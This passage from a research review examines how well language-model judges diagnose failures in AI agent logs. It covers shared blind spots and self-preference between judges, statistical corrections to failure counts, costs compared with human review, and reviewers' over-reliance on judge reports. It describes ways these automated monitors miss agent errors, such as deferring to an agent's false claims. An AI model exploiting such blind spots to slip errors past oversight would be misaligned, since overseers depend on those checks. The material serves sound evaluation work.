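| Hide the agent's reasoning | All judges find more errors | Acceptance of the agent's account |
| Have an unrelated model reword the agent's text, keeping the facts | The own-family gap shrinks | Self-preference |
| Make both changes | An own-family gap remains | Shared blind spot |

The researchers should hide only the agent's private reasoning and claims that the rest of the log can confirm or refute. In the T-shirt run, the wrong count is in the agent's message to the customer, so a judge that couldn't see that message would have no error to find.

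The test should include runs without errors, because otherwise a judge that flags almost everything would appear to find most errors. *trajectory-judge* (2026) pairs faulty runs with clean ones for this reason. The test would also have to be large, since reliably detecting a fall in recall from 60% to 50% between two separate sets of errors takes about 390 errors in each set. TRAIL, one of the larger labelled datasets, has 841 errors in total.

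The phone benchmark already has much of what is needed to answer this question, including a record of the agents' reasoning. Its verdicts cover only success and failure, but an easy first step would be to count, for each pairing of judge and agent, the failed runs that the judge accepted as successes.

### Another family, a panel or outside evidence

Using a judge from a different model family is the obvious remedy for self-preference, but it helps less with errors that both models tend to miss. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured the errors of 21 judge configurations on labels for online products, not agent runs. The errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. If these values held for two judges that each miss 30% of an agent's errors, 20% of the errors would be missed by both judges if they came from the same family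 and 16% if they came from different families, compared with 9% if the judges were independent.

Larger panels soon reach a limit. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as this number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between nine judges on a text-labelling task, which made them equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the texts, and no way of counting their votes could correct those errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges that compared pairs of responses were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

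A panel can still be worthwhile. The 21 configurations in SynthAVE were more accurate together than any one of them alone, even though they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. None of these three panels judged agent runs. The three judges in INFUSE did, and they disagreed on only 9.1% of the runs, but their agreement on the rest doesn't show how often all three were wrong.

The voting rule also affects how many errors a panel of judges misses. Suppose three independent judges each miss 30% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of correct steps. A majority vote still misses 21.6% of errors, because it discards errors that only one judge flags. Accepting a flag from any judge cuts the misses to 2.7% but raises false alarms to 14.3% of correct steps. The second rule is better for finding errors that agents overlook, if someone can check the flags.

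Evidence from outside the models, such as a test result or the state of a database, can expose an error that every model in a panel would miss. But Brown and colleagues found that a judge can collect the right evidence and still defer to a false claim. When they added a one-line instruction not to trust earlier verdicts, a note giving such a verdict overturned 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts, down from 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of the wrong ones, down from 30%. When a program can settle the point, it is safer to base that part of the verdict on the program's result than to give the result to the judge as more evidence.

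## Can failure counts from an imperfect judge be trusted?

Researchers who apply a judge to hundreds or thousands of runs usually report a percentage for each failure category. A wrong label matters less in a count than in a single diagnosis, because a missed error in one run can offset a false alarm in another. But misses and false alarms cancel out only at one failure rate. At any other rate the count is biased, and labelling more runs with the same judge doesn't reduce the bias.

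### Judge labels as published data

Cemri and colleagues published MAST-Data, 1,642 runs by seven multi-agent systems, with the judge's failure labels and a reason for each label. They describe 210 of the runs as also labelled by people, but the human-labelled set they released contains only 21. Several of their findings come from comparing the judge's counts. For example, they report that MetaGPT, which writes software with a team of agents, had 60% to 68% fewer design and coordination failures than a similar system called ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures.

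The published percentages need careful reading even before any correction. They appear to be shares of all labels, not of runs, because the 14 categories add up to 100% even though a run can have several labels. In the test against human labels, the judge gave about two labels per run. At that rate, the 15.7% for repeated steps would mean that the judge found them in about 32% of runs, and the 1.5% for role violations would mean about 3% of runs. Shares of labels are also awkward to compare, because additional labels in one category lower the share of every other.

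Other teams have since applied the same categories to new agents. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) covers 310 runs in which an agent investigated faults in IT systems. Failed runs averaged 2.6 failure categories with Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 with Kimi-K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. The article recommends different repairs for each model based on such figures, but it doesn't explain how the team assigned the labels and doesn't report any check against human labels. It also says the MAST categories were derived from over 1,600 runs, although people drafted them from only 150.

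Wang, Wen and colleagues are more open about the limits of their labels. Claude alone labelled their 95 failed runs, and they acknowledge having no measure of human agreement and not choosing the runs at random. As a partial check, they compared the step where Claude placed the origin of the failure with the human label in Who&When, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of runs (45% of the long ones). This check doesn't validate their most striking count, that 72% of the failed runs already contained evidence against the error before the failure. The true figure would be 64% if Claude recognised such evidence with a recall of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, and 89% if the recall were 0.80 and the specificity 0.95.

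### Correcting the count with recall and specificity

Those two figures come from a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let p be the prevalence of a failure category, R the judge's recall and S its specificity. The judge flags a share R of the runs that contain the failure and a share 1 − S of those that don't, so the observed rate o is:

o = pR + (1 − p)(1 − S)

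Solving for p gives the corrected rate:

p = (o + S − 1) / (R + S − 1)

For the MAST judge, R is 0.77 and S is about 0.97, so the denominator is 0.74. If those values held for every category, the correction would work like this:

| Share of runs the judge flags | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 1% | −2.7% |
| 3% | 0% |
| 5% | 2.7% |
| 11.5% | 11.5% |
| 20% | 23.0% |
| 30% | 36.5% |

The judge overcounts rare categories, because nearly every run lacks the error and could be falsely flagged, and undercounts common ones, because it misses almost a quarter of the real cases. The two effects cancel when a category's true rate is (1 − S) / (2 − R − S), where R is the judge's recall and S is its specificity. Here that rate is 11.5%.

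A negative rate is impossible, so the pooled values can't be right for every category, and each category needs its own recall and specificity. Withheld information accounts for 0.85% of the labels in MAST-Data, or perhaps 1.7% of runs. At a specificity of 0.97, false alarms alone would flag more runs than that, so the judge's specificity must be higher for this category. For role violations, the pooled values give a corrected rate of about zero. There may well be real violations in the data, but the pooled values can't establish that.

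Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to language-model judges and add a confidence interval. If the judge labels n runs, and people have labelled m₁ runs with the failure and m₀ without it, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)² S(1 − S)/m₀ + p² R(1 − R)/m₁] / (R + S − 1)²

Suppose the judge flags 30% of 1,642 runs. The usual interval for that percentage is about 2 points either way. But if R and S come from 21 human-labelled runs, 8 with the failure and 13 without, the corrected rate is 36.5%, give or take 17 points. Running the judge on a million more runs would narrow that interval by less than half a point on each side, because it would shrink only the first term, and most of the uncertainty comes from having so few human labels. The formula is rough for such small numbers, and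 Lee and colleagues add one right and one wrong answer to each group to make it more reliable.

Lee and colleagues also work out which mix of human labels helps most. When the judge flags 5% of runs, the best mix has about seven runs without the failure for each run with it, while a random sample would have about 36. People can therefore save work by looking for extra runs with the failure, but they have to find them without using the judge's flags, or the measured recall will be too high.

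The team tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They used 10% of the votes to measure a judge's errors, then corrected its estimates of how often each of six models won. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. The intervals were wide, though, spanning 18 to 27 percentage points. Agent runs add difficulties that this test didn't cover, such as long logs and categories that occur in very few runs.

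### Adding the average difference

The other main method doesn't use recall or specificity. People label a random sample of the runs, and the team calculates how far the judge's rate on that sample differs from theirs. It then adds the difference to the judge's rate on the remaining runs:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the other runs + (human rate − judge's rate on the sample)

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023 for combining many model predictions with a few reliable measurements.

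Suppose a team has 2,200 runs and wants to know how often the agent misreads a tool's output. People label 200 runs chosen at random, and the judge labels all of them. On the sample, the results are:

| | People: yes | People: no |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: yes | 54 | 4 |
| Judge: no | 16 | 126 |

People found the error in 70 of the 200 runs (35%), and the judge found it in 58 (29%), a difference of 6 points. If the judge flags 30% of the other 2,000 runs, adding those 6 points gives a corrected rate of 36%.

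The interval has to allow for chance in both groups. On the sample, the human and judge labels differ in 20 of 200 runs, so the variance of the difference is 20/200 − 0.06² = 0.0964. Then:

standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70/2,000 + 0.0964/200) = 0.024

The 95% interval is 1.96 times this on either side, or 31% to 41%. The same data can be used in several ways:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
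| Judge's raw count | 30.0% | ± 2.0 points |
| The 200 human labels alone | 35.0% | ± 6.6 points |
| Recall and specificity | 36.4% | ± 6.1 points |
| Average difference | 36.0% | ± 4.7 points |
| Weighted difference | 35.7% | ± 4.4 points |

The raw count has the narrowest interval but is probably the furthest from the true count. Its interval covers only chance variation in which runs the team collected, not the judge's mistakes.

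The last row uses a refinement called PPI++, which starts from the human rate and adjusts it by a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's two rates:

corrected rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other runs − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the simple method. The best λ, about 0.74 here, is smaller when the judge tracks the human labels poorly, and at λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels. A bad judge therefore does little harm to this estimate, whereas in the first method it makes the denominator small and the result unstable.

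*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a large random sample, the average difference always has a smaller variance than the correction by recall and specificity. It also shows that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. *PRECISE* (2026) and *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extend the approach to judges that assess rankings.

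### When the labelled sample doesn't match the runs

The average difference depends on how common the failure is in the labelled sample. A judge with a recall of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 30% of runs when the true failure rate is 36.5%. If the team reuses labels from an earlier month, when only 10% of runs had the failure, the judge's misses and false alarms nearly cancel out in that sample. The average difference is then −0.4 points, and the "corrected" rate is 29.6%. If the team instead filled the sample with difficult runs, half of which had the failure, the "corrected" rate is 40%.

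Lee and colleagues found the same problem in simulations where the labelled sample had a different success rate from the runs being counted. The average difference gave biased results and the correction by recall and specificity did not, so they recommend the correction despite its wider intervals. Which paper's advice to follow depends mostly on whether the team can label a fresh random sample. The average difference is better if it can. If the team has to reuse old labels, the correction by recall and specificity is safer, provided that the judge has the same error rates on the new runs.

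Both methods also need weights, as a recall estimate does, when the team samples flagged and unflagged runs separately. Suppose people label 100 runs that the judge flagged and 100 that it didn't. With the same judge and true rate, they would find the failure in about 94 of the flagged runs and 12 of the unflagged ones. The unweighted counts then give a recall of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.94. With those values, the first formula changes the observed 30% to 29%, which is slightly further from the true 36.5%.

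A change of judge is fairly easy to handle. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the team can run the new judge on the runs people have already labelled and measure its errors again. A change in the codebook is harder because it makes the human labels out of date. Suppose the team widens "misinterpretation of tool output" to include omitted facts. The judge using the new definition flags 38% of the 2,000 runs and 37% of the sample, where the old human rate is still 35%. The average difference is now −2 points, and the corrected rate is 36%, the same as before, because the calculation treats all the newly covered omissions as false alarms. People have to relabel the sample under the new definition for the correction to be valid.

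### Two agents with the same failure rate

Comparisons between agents are less reliable than single failure rates, because the judge may be better at spotting one agent's errors than another's. One agent might write longer logs or describe its mistakes more persuasively, or the judge might be lenient towards agents from its own model family.

Suppose agents A and B each misread a tool's output in 30% of 1,000 runs. The judge has a specificity of 0.97 on both, but its recall is 0.85 on A and 0.65 on B.

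| | Agent A | Agent B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0 |
| Judge's count | 27.6% | 21.6% | 6.0 points |
| Corrected with a shared recall of 0.75 | 34.2% | 25.8% | 8.3 points |
| Corrected with separate recalls | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0 |

The 6-point difference in the raw counts has an interval of about 4 points either way, so anyone using a standard significance test would conclude that B is the better agent. Correcting both agents' counts with the same R and S makes matters worse, because the formula divides the difference by R + S − 1, here 0.72, which enlarges it whether or not it is real.

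Correcting each agent's failure count separately requires human labels for each agent. To detect a gap in recall this large with reasonable reliability, a team would need about 70 real cases from each agent, or roughly 240 randomly chosen runs each. The 21 human-labelled runs behind the MAST judge, spread over several systems, are far too few to show whether the judge detects MetaGPT's errors as well as ChatDev's.

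This matters less when the reported difference is large. In the IBM and Berkeley figures, failed runs had twice as many failure categories with GPT-OSS-120B as with Gemini-3-Flash. If both models really had four per failed run, the judge would have to find only 58% of Gemini's but all of GPT-OSS's, and also wrongly flag 13% of the categories that GPT-OSS's runs didn't contain. That is possible but unlikely, so GPT-OSS probably fails in more ways. The smaller gap between Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS (4.7 and 5.3) is much less certain. A judge with a specificity of 97% could produce it even if both models had the same number of categories per failed run, if its recall were 72% on Kimi-K2 and 82% on GPT-OSS.

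Fiedler found a severe case of such differential error in exam questions with known answers. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions. On biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The table gives the estimates of Gemma's lead when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw marks | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
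| Recall and specificity, shared | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Recall and specificity, separate | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw marks ranked the wrong model first, and the shared correction widened its lead. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. R + S − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The separate correction divides by this value, and Gemma's was so close to zero that the correction was useless. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated the gap between them.

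Fiedler recommends publishing R + S − 1 for each model, with an interval for the difference between them. A clear difference is a strong warning against sharing a correction, but a shared correction can mislead even without one. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero and the two models were practically tied, yet the shared correction put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points. The separate PPI++ estimate was close to zero. When the diagnostics are poor, Fiedler recommends weakening the claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable estimate.

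Another approach is to correct the judge's answers before counting them. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a judge's confidence to reduce its bias across many groups of answers at once, such as those from its own model family. In tests where the judge chose between pairs of answers, the method reduced bias even for groups the researchers had not specified. Whether it would do the same for failure categories in long trajectories is an open question.

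### Right rankings from wrong answers

A developer deciding which agent in a team to repair first may not need exact percentages, only which agent causes the most failures. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a judge could identify that agent in the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When. GPT-4o often picked the wrong agent in individual runs, but its combined answers under all three reading procedures showed the WebSurfer as the agent that most often caused failure, matching the human labels. Two of the three procedures also gave the right top two. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge is more useful for statistics than for individual runs.

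As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose people blame four agents for 30, 15, 8 and 5 failures. A judge that is right half the time, and otherwise picks one of the other three agents at random with equal probability, would assign them about 20, 15, 12 and 11 failures on average. The ranking stays the same, but the first agent's share falls from 52% to 34%, and the last agent's rises from 9% to 20%. A team that divided its repair budget in proportion to the judge's counts would spend too much on the agents that rarely fail.

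The ranking stays correct here only because the judge's mistakes don't favour any agent. If the judge tends to blame one agent, the ranking can be wrong however many runs it reads. That bias can also give the right answer by luck, since a judge that always blamed the WebSurfer would pass Zhang and colleagues' test for identifying the agent with the most failures. Their result is encouraging but weak, because they ranked only four agents and used the same model for all three procedures.

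The human ranking is also questionable, because the annotators often blamed the WebSurfer for runs that a content filter had cut short. Wang, Wen and colleagues warn that a method that learns to make the same mistake will score well on the benchmark. The judge and the annotators may have agreed on which agent to blame most partly because both overlooked the filter.

Failure categories are harder to rank, because there are more of them and their counts are often close. In MAST-Data, repeated steps are the most common label (15.7% of labels), followed by mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its actions (13.2%). At two labels per run, these would be 32% and 27% of runs. Repetition is conspicuous, so the judge may well detect a larger share of it. If the judge's recall were 0.85 for repeated steps and 0.70 for mismatches, with a specificity of 0.97 for both, each category would actually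 occur in about 35% of runs.

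## When is a judge worth using instead of human review?

A judge costs far less per run than a person, so the decision depends mostly on which of the judge's mistakes a team can accept. Most teams can use both, with a judge on every run and human review of some, but they then have to decide which runs people should review.

### What people cost

Four teams have published how long people took to label agent runs.

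| Dataset | Time per run | Total | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL | 30 minutes (web research) or 40 (coding) | not given | One annotator marks every error and rates the run |
| TRAIL with checks | about 110 or 120 minutes | not given | The same, plus four rounds of verification |
| AgentRx | 20 to 24 minutes | 42.7 hours for 115 runs | One reading per run, to mark all failures and choose the first unrecoverable one |
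| Who&When | about 27 minutes | 84.3 hours for 184 runs | Three experts name the agent, the step and the reason |
| TELBench | over 45 minutes | over 2,100 hours for 2,790 runs | Two experts per run check errors proposed by models, revise them and settle disagreements |

Zhang and colleagues explain that Who&When annotators sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used, to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. This helps explain the 27 minutes, even though about two thirds of the runs have ten steps or fewer. Deshpande and colleagues note that such outside checks would have added to TRAIL's times too. Wang, Feng and colleagues report that each of TELBench's seven experts spent over 300 hours on the work, even with model suggestions.

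TRAIL's annotators earned $12.66 per run, or $19 to $25 an hour. If the people who verified the labels had earned the same rate, a fully checked run would have cost about $40. A developer who reviews runs at work probably costs more per hour than these annotators, which strengthens the financial case for using a judge.

### What the judge costs

As of late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much. The costs in the table are published token counts multiplied by the input prices.

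| Log and procedure | Tokens per run | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRx retail, log read once | 4,889 | $0.02 | $0.01 |
| Who&When long runs, all at once | 17,106 | $0.07 | $0.03 |
| Who&When long runs, binary search | 34,659 | $0.14 | $0.07 |
| Who&When long runs, step by step | 87,720 | $0.35 | $0.18 |
| Who&When long runs, hybrid | 149,177 | $0.60 | $0.30 |
| TRAIL web research, log read once | 286,850 | $1.15 | $0.57 |
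| TRAIL coding, log read once | 616,920 | $2.47 | $1.23 |

These figures are rough because models divide text into tokens differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tokeniser counted 18% more tokens in the TRAIL coding logs than OpenAI's did. The table also leaves out the cost of output tokens, which are priced higher than input tokens. A correct TRAIL answer is 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but a judge may write much more while it reasons. With Opus 5.5, 5,000 tokens of reasoning and reply cost $0.10, which is more than the input costs for a typical long Who&When run.

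Discounts can offset some of this. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait. It also charges much less for text repeated from an earlier request, which suits step-by-step reading. If Anthropic charges the full rate plus a 25% storage fee the first time the judge reads each part of a 17,000-token log, and Opus 5.5's 5% rate each time the judge rereads it, the $0.35 in the table falls to about $0.10.

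The hybrid uses 42% more tokens than its two component procedures when run separately. One likely reason is that its second stage checks only one agent's steps, so it may read further into the log before stopping. Even so, the hybrid costs only $0.60 and finds the right step almost three times as often as the cheapest procedure. That accuracy is worth the extra 53 cents, since having a person read the log costs more than $10.

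The judge's price advantage over human review shrinks on long logs because the judge's cost rises in proportion to the number of tokens. Human reading time can rise more slowly. Barke and colleagues found that people took only 20% longer to read the Magentic-One runs in AgentRx than the retail runs, although the Magentic-One runs contain 3.4 times as many tokens. At TRAIL's hourly pay, a person costs about 130 times as much as Opus 5.5 on a Magentic-One run but only five times as much on a raw TRAIL coding log.

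### The cost of getting started

Human reviewers and judges both need a codebook to label runs consistently, so the expense of developing one hardly affects the choice between them. Cemri and colleagues spent at least 130 hours on the reading and discussion behind the MAST codebook. That time would cost roughly $2,500 to $3,300 at TRAIL's pay rates.

Validation is an extra cost of using a judge. Let h be the cost of one human reading, j the cost of one judge reading and v the number of runs that people label to test the judge. Using the judge alone is cheaper than having people read all N runs when:

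N > v × h / (h − j)

If human review costs $12.66 per run (h), the judge costs $1.25 per run (j), and validation takes 200 runs, the break-even point is 222 runs. The judge's $1.25 covers reading a TRAIL web-research log and includes $0.10 for the output. For a team with fewer than 222 runs, reviewing them all by hand costs less. Validation costs $2,532, and the team has to repeat at least part of it whenever the judge or the agent changes.

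Validating a judge is much more expensive when the failure is rare. If a failure occurs in 1.5% of runs, finding 20 examples would require labelling about 1,300 runs, which would cost about $16,500. A team with only 1,000 runs to examine would spend less by having people read them all.

### A mixed design for 1,000 runs

Suppose the judge reads every run and people then read a share s of them. The cost per run is:

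j + s × h

This is cheaper than full human review as long as s is below 1 − j/h, which is 90% at the prices above. The remaining errors also matter. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs contain a certain failure, and the judge has the recall of 0.77 and specificity of 0.97 reconstructed for MAST. It then correctly flags 154 of the 200 runs and wrongly flags 24 of the other 800. Assume also that people recognise the failure in 90% of the runs that contain it and never raise a false alarm.

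| Design | Runs people read | Cost | Failures missed | False flags left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 1,000 | $12,660 | 20 | 0 |
| Judge alone | 0 | $1,250 | 46 | 24 |
| People check the flagged runs | 178 | $3,503 | 61 | 0 |
| People check the flagged runs and 100 random others | 278 | $4,769 | 56 | 0 |

The costs don't include the codebook or validation. Checking only the flagged runs removes the false alarms but can't recover any of the 46 failures the judge missed. In this example, the check also adds 15 misses because people wrongly reject some correct flags. They would probably reject fewer correct flags if the judge quoted its evidence.

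Full human review finds 26 more failures than the judge alone and costs $11,410 more, or about $440 for each additional failure. Human review is worth the money if a missed failure costs more than that, or somewhat less if false flags are also expensive. $440 is probably too much for a retail agent that occasionally miscounts T-shirts, but it may be cheap for one that sends refunds to the wrong customers.

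### Which runs should people read?

Reviewing 100 random runs, as in the last design, is an inefficient way to find missed failures. Only 46 of the 822 unflagged runs contain one, so people find about five in the random sample, at a cost of $250 per failure. They would find more with a good way of choosing runs.

#### Low confidence

One option is to have people review the runs on which the judge is least confident. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a similar system, which passes less confident answers to a stronger model and accepts the rest. Its judge returns a probability for each possible answer. Using the judge's confidence to detect its errors gave an AUROC of 0.76 (chance is 0.5), and 0.84 on pairs of answers matched for style.

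If the judge's confidence had an AUROC of 0.76 on the 822 unflagged runs, and was normally distributed with equal variance for right and wrong answers, the 100 runs with the lowest confidence would contain about 18 of the 46 missed failures. A random 100 would contain about 6. Human review would cost about $76 per failure found in the low-confidence runs, instead of $250 in the random ones.

A judge's confidence is less useful for sorting cases when the judge is often confident and wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* also includes a test on prose without a reference answer, where every language-model judge was confident but near chance. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a judge decided which of two stories was more similar to a third and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. At ratings of 2 or 3, it agreed with people about as often as chance. It agreed with confident annotators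 at least 94.6% of the time when its rating was 5, but only at chance when its rating was 4. The judge also gave most cases a 5, so the rating couldn't distinguish among most of them.

None of these tests used agent runs. The closest evidence is a small check in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, where the classifier was right more often when it reported high confidence. A team should therefore test the judge's confidence on its own labelled runs and use the results to set a cut-off. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) compares methods for choosing which of a judge's answers to accept, so that the accepted answers agree with people at a rate set in advance. Treating the judge's stated confidence as its actual rate of agreement, for example by accepting answers at 90% confidence to get 90% agreement, was unreliable. The better methods used 500 labelled cases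 to set the cut-off.

A judge's low confidence can also mean that the run is ambiguous, and a single expert's label may then do little to resolve it. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) deals with separating the sources of uncertainty to choose which runs experts should label.

#### Disagreement between judges

A team can also run two judges and read the cases where they disagree. If both judges cost the same, the cost per run becomes 2j + s × h. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a paper on compressed financial language models, gives enough detail to estimate how well this works. DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 judged 3,000 answers and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled all 252, plus 252 of the cases where the judges agreed, without seeing either judge's verdict.

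After weighting, DeepSeek matched the human on 91.4% of the 3,000 answers, so it was wrong on about 258. When the judges disagreed, the human sided with DeepSeek three times out of five, so about 100 of its errors were among those answers. The other 150 or so must be among the 2,748 answers on which the judges agreed.

| | Answers | DeepSeek's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges disagree | 252 | about 100 | 40% |
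| Judges agree | 2,748 | about 150 | 5 to 6% |

Reading only the cases where Claude and DeepSeek disagree finds almost five times as many errors per case as reading cases at random. But it misses about 60% of DeepSeek's errors, because Claude made the same ones. This agrees with the evidence that different models often share mistakes, though the shared proportion could be quite different for agent runs.

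#### High stakes

The third option is to read runs where a mistake would have serious consequences, even if the judge is probably right. The severity of errors varies a lot by category. Deshpande and colleagues found that about 44% of TRAIL's output errors, such as bad formatting, had a low impact, while failures of outside services were rare but could be catastrophic.

If people use the judge's category to choose which runs to review, they will never see a serious error that the judge misses. Selecting runs by what the agent did is safer. For example, a simple program can find every run in which the retail agent used a tool that changes the shop's database.

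#### Why some runs must be random

Human reviewers should always read some runs chosen at random, because every other way of choosing runs misses certain errors. If a failure is not in the codebook, the judge may leave it unflagged with high confidence, and a second judge may give the same verdict. Reading a random sample can reveal such failures and provides a fair estimate of how many errors the judge misses.

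The random sample can be small and still be informative. If people read 100 random unflagged runs and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the unflagged runs contain one, assuming they would recognise any failure they read. In the example, that is at most about 24 of the 822 runs. The true share there is 5.6%, so a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain at least one failure.

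Reviewers should read the randomly chosen runs without seeing the judge's verdict, as with any validation sample, and the team should keep these runs separate from those it chose for low confidence or high stakes. Regularly reading random runs can also reveal a drop in the judge's accuracy after a new version of the agent makes different mistakes.

### Does a judge's report help the reviewer?

People may review a run faster if they start from the step that the judge named. On a 36-step retail run, suppose a developer first reads that step and the five on either side, then reads the other 25 steps only if the failure isn't there. If a is the share of runs in which the failure is within five steps of the judge's answer, the average number of steps read is:

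11 + (1 − a) × 25

With the plain GPT-5 judge in AgentRx, a is 67% and the developer reads about 19 steps. With the best set of constraint checks, a is 84% and the developer reads about 15. The second result would roughly halve the reading, but only if the developer can tell when the failure isn't in the first 11 steps. In the T-shirt run, a report naming the missing authentication at step 3 would direct the developer to a real policy violation, and they might stop there without noticing the miscount.

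Experiments with people give mixed results. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* tested a system that presents a failed run as a diagram with a written explanation and suggested fixes. With the system, the 20 participants understood failures 2.8 times faster than with the raw log, and identified the root cause 89% of the time compared with 42%. The system changed the presentation as well as adding a diagnosis, so the improvement may not come mainly from the diagnosis.

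*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) tested an interactive debugger that shows a run as a structured conversation and lets developers pause and edit it. Twelve participants scored 67% on interpreting runs with the debugger and 64% without it, a negligible difference in such a small group. The debugger helped more clearly with finding bugs in the agent's own program, which participants did only 17% of the time without it.

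Explanations can also seem more useful than they are. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), a model rewrote Python error messages. Programmers rated the rewritten messages more favourably than the originals, but didn't reliably fix more bugs, fix them faster or need fewer attempts. A team testing a judge should therefore measure correct diagnoses and the time they take, not just whether developers like its reports.

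The main danger is over-reliance, where people accept a wrong report that they would have rejected had they read the run themselves. Barke and colleagues warn that people may treat a judge's explanations as guarantees. Suppose a judge names the right step in a share a of runs, and reviewers accept all its correct reports but replace only a share d of the wrong ones with the right answer. Their accuracy is:

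a + (1 − a) × d

If the judge is right 43% of the time, as in the revised AgentRx result for retail runs, reviewers have to correct 74% of its wrong reports to match someone who is right 85% of the time unaided. If they correct only half, their accuracy falls to 71%. They would probably work faster and feel more certain, so the loss might go unnoticed.

There is little direct evidence on how often reviewers accept wrong reports about agent runs. A team can measure this by mixing deliberately wrong reports into the queue and counting how many the reviewers correct. The annotation tool for TELBench saves a label only after an expert has reviewed it, so a model's suggestion can't become a label automatically, but an expert can still approve it carelessly. Asking reviewers to write down their own answer before they see the judge's is safer, but it loses most of the time the judge would save.

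### Which mistakes can each use tolerate?

A judge is worth using to sort a debugging queue, because a developer looking for examples of a failure can tolerate many false alarms. Suppose the failure occurs in 1.5% of runs and only 29% of the judge's flags are correct. At 20 minutes per run, the developer would need about 70 minutes to find each real case by reading flagged runs, compared with about 22 hours by reading runs at random. Missed cases matter little, provided that the judge doesn't consistently overlook one version of the problem. The developer should still confirm the diagnosis before changing the agent.

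A judge can be used to report category shares even if some of its labels are wrong, as long as people label a random sample and the team uses it to correct the totals. Without that correction, the choice of judge can noticeably change the figures. When *Damage Predicts Recovery* replaced DeepSeek with Claude, scores rose by 4 to 15 points, although every significant comparison it tested kept its direction. A judge whose mistakes nearly all go one way can still provide an upper or lower bound. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), the judge accepted no bad solutions among 292 labelled cases but recognised only 64.6% of the good ones, so its success rates are probably too low.

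A judge shouldn't replace human review in a single high-stakes case, such as deciding whether an agent broke a rule before a team refunds a customer or reports an incident. Errors in other runs can't offset a mistake in this one, and a judge that is accurate on average may still be wrong about an unusual case. The merge-conflict paper describes its judge's acceptances as trustworthy because none were false in the main test, but the judge accepted two of the four bad solutions in a smaller test of whether solutions were valid on their own. Two people should read the run independently before they look at the judge's report. The two readings cost about $25 in total at TRAIL's pay rate.
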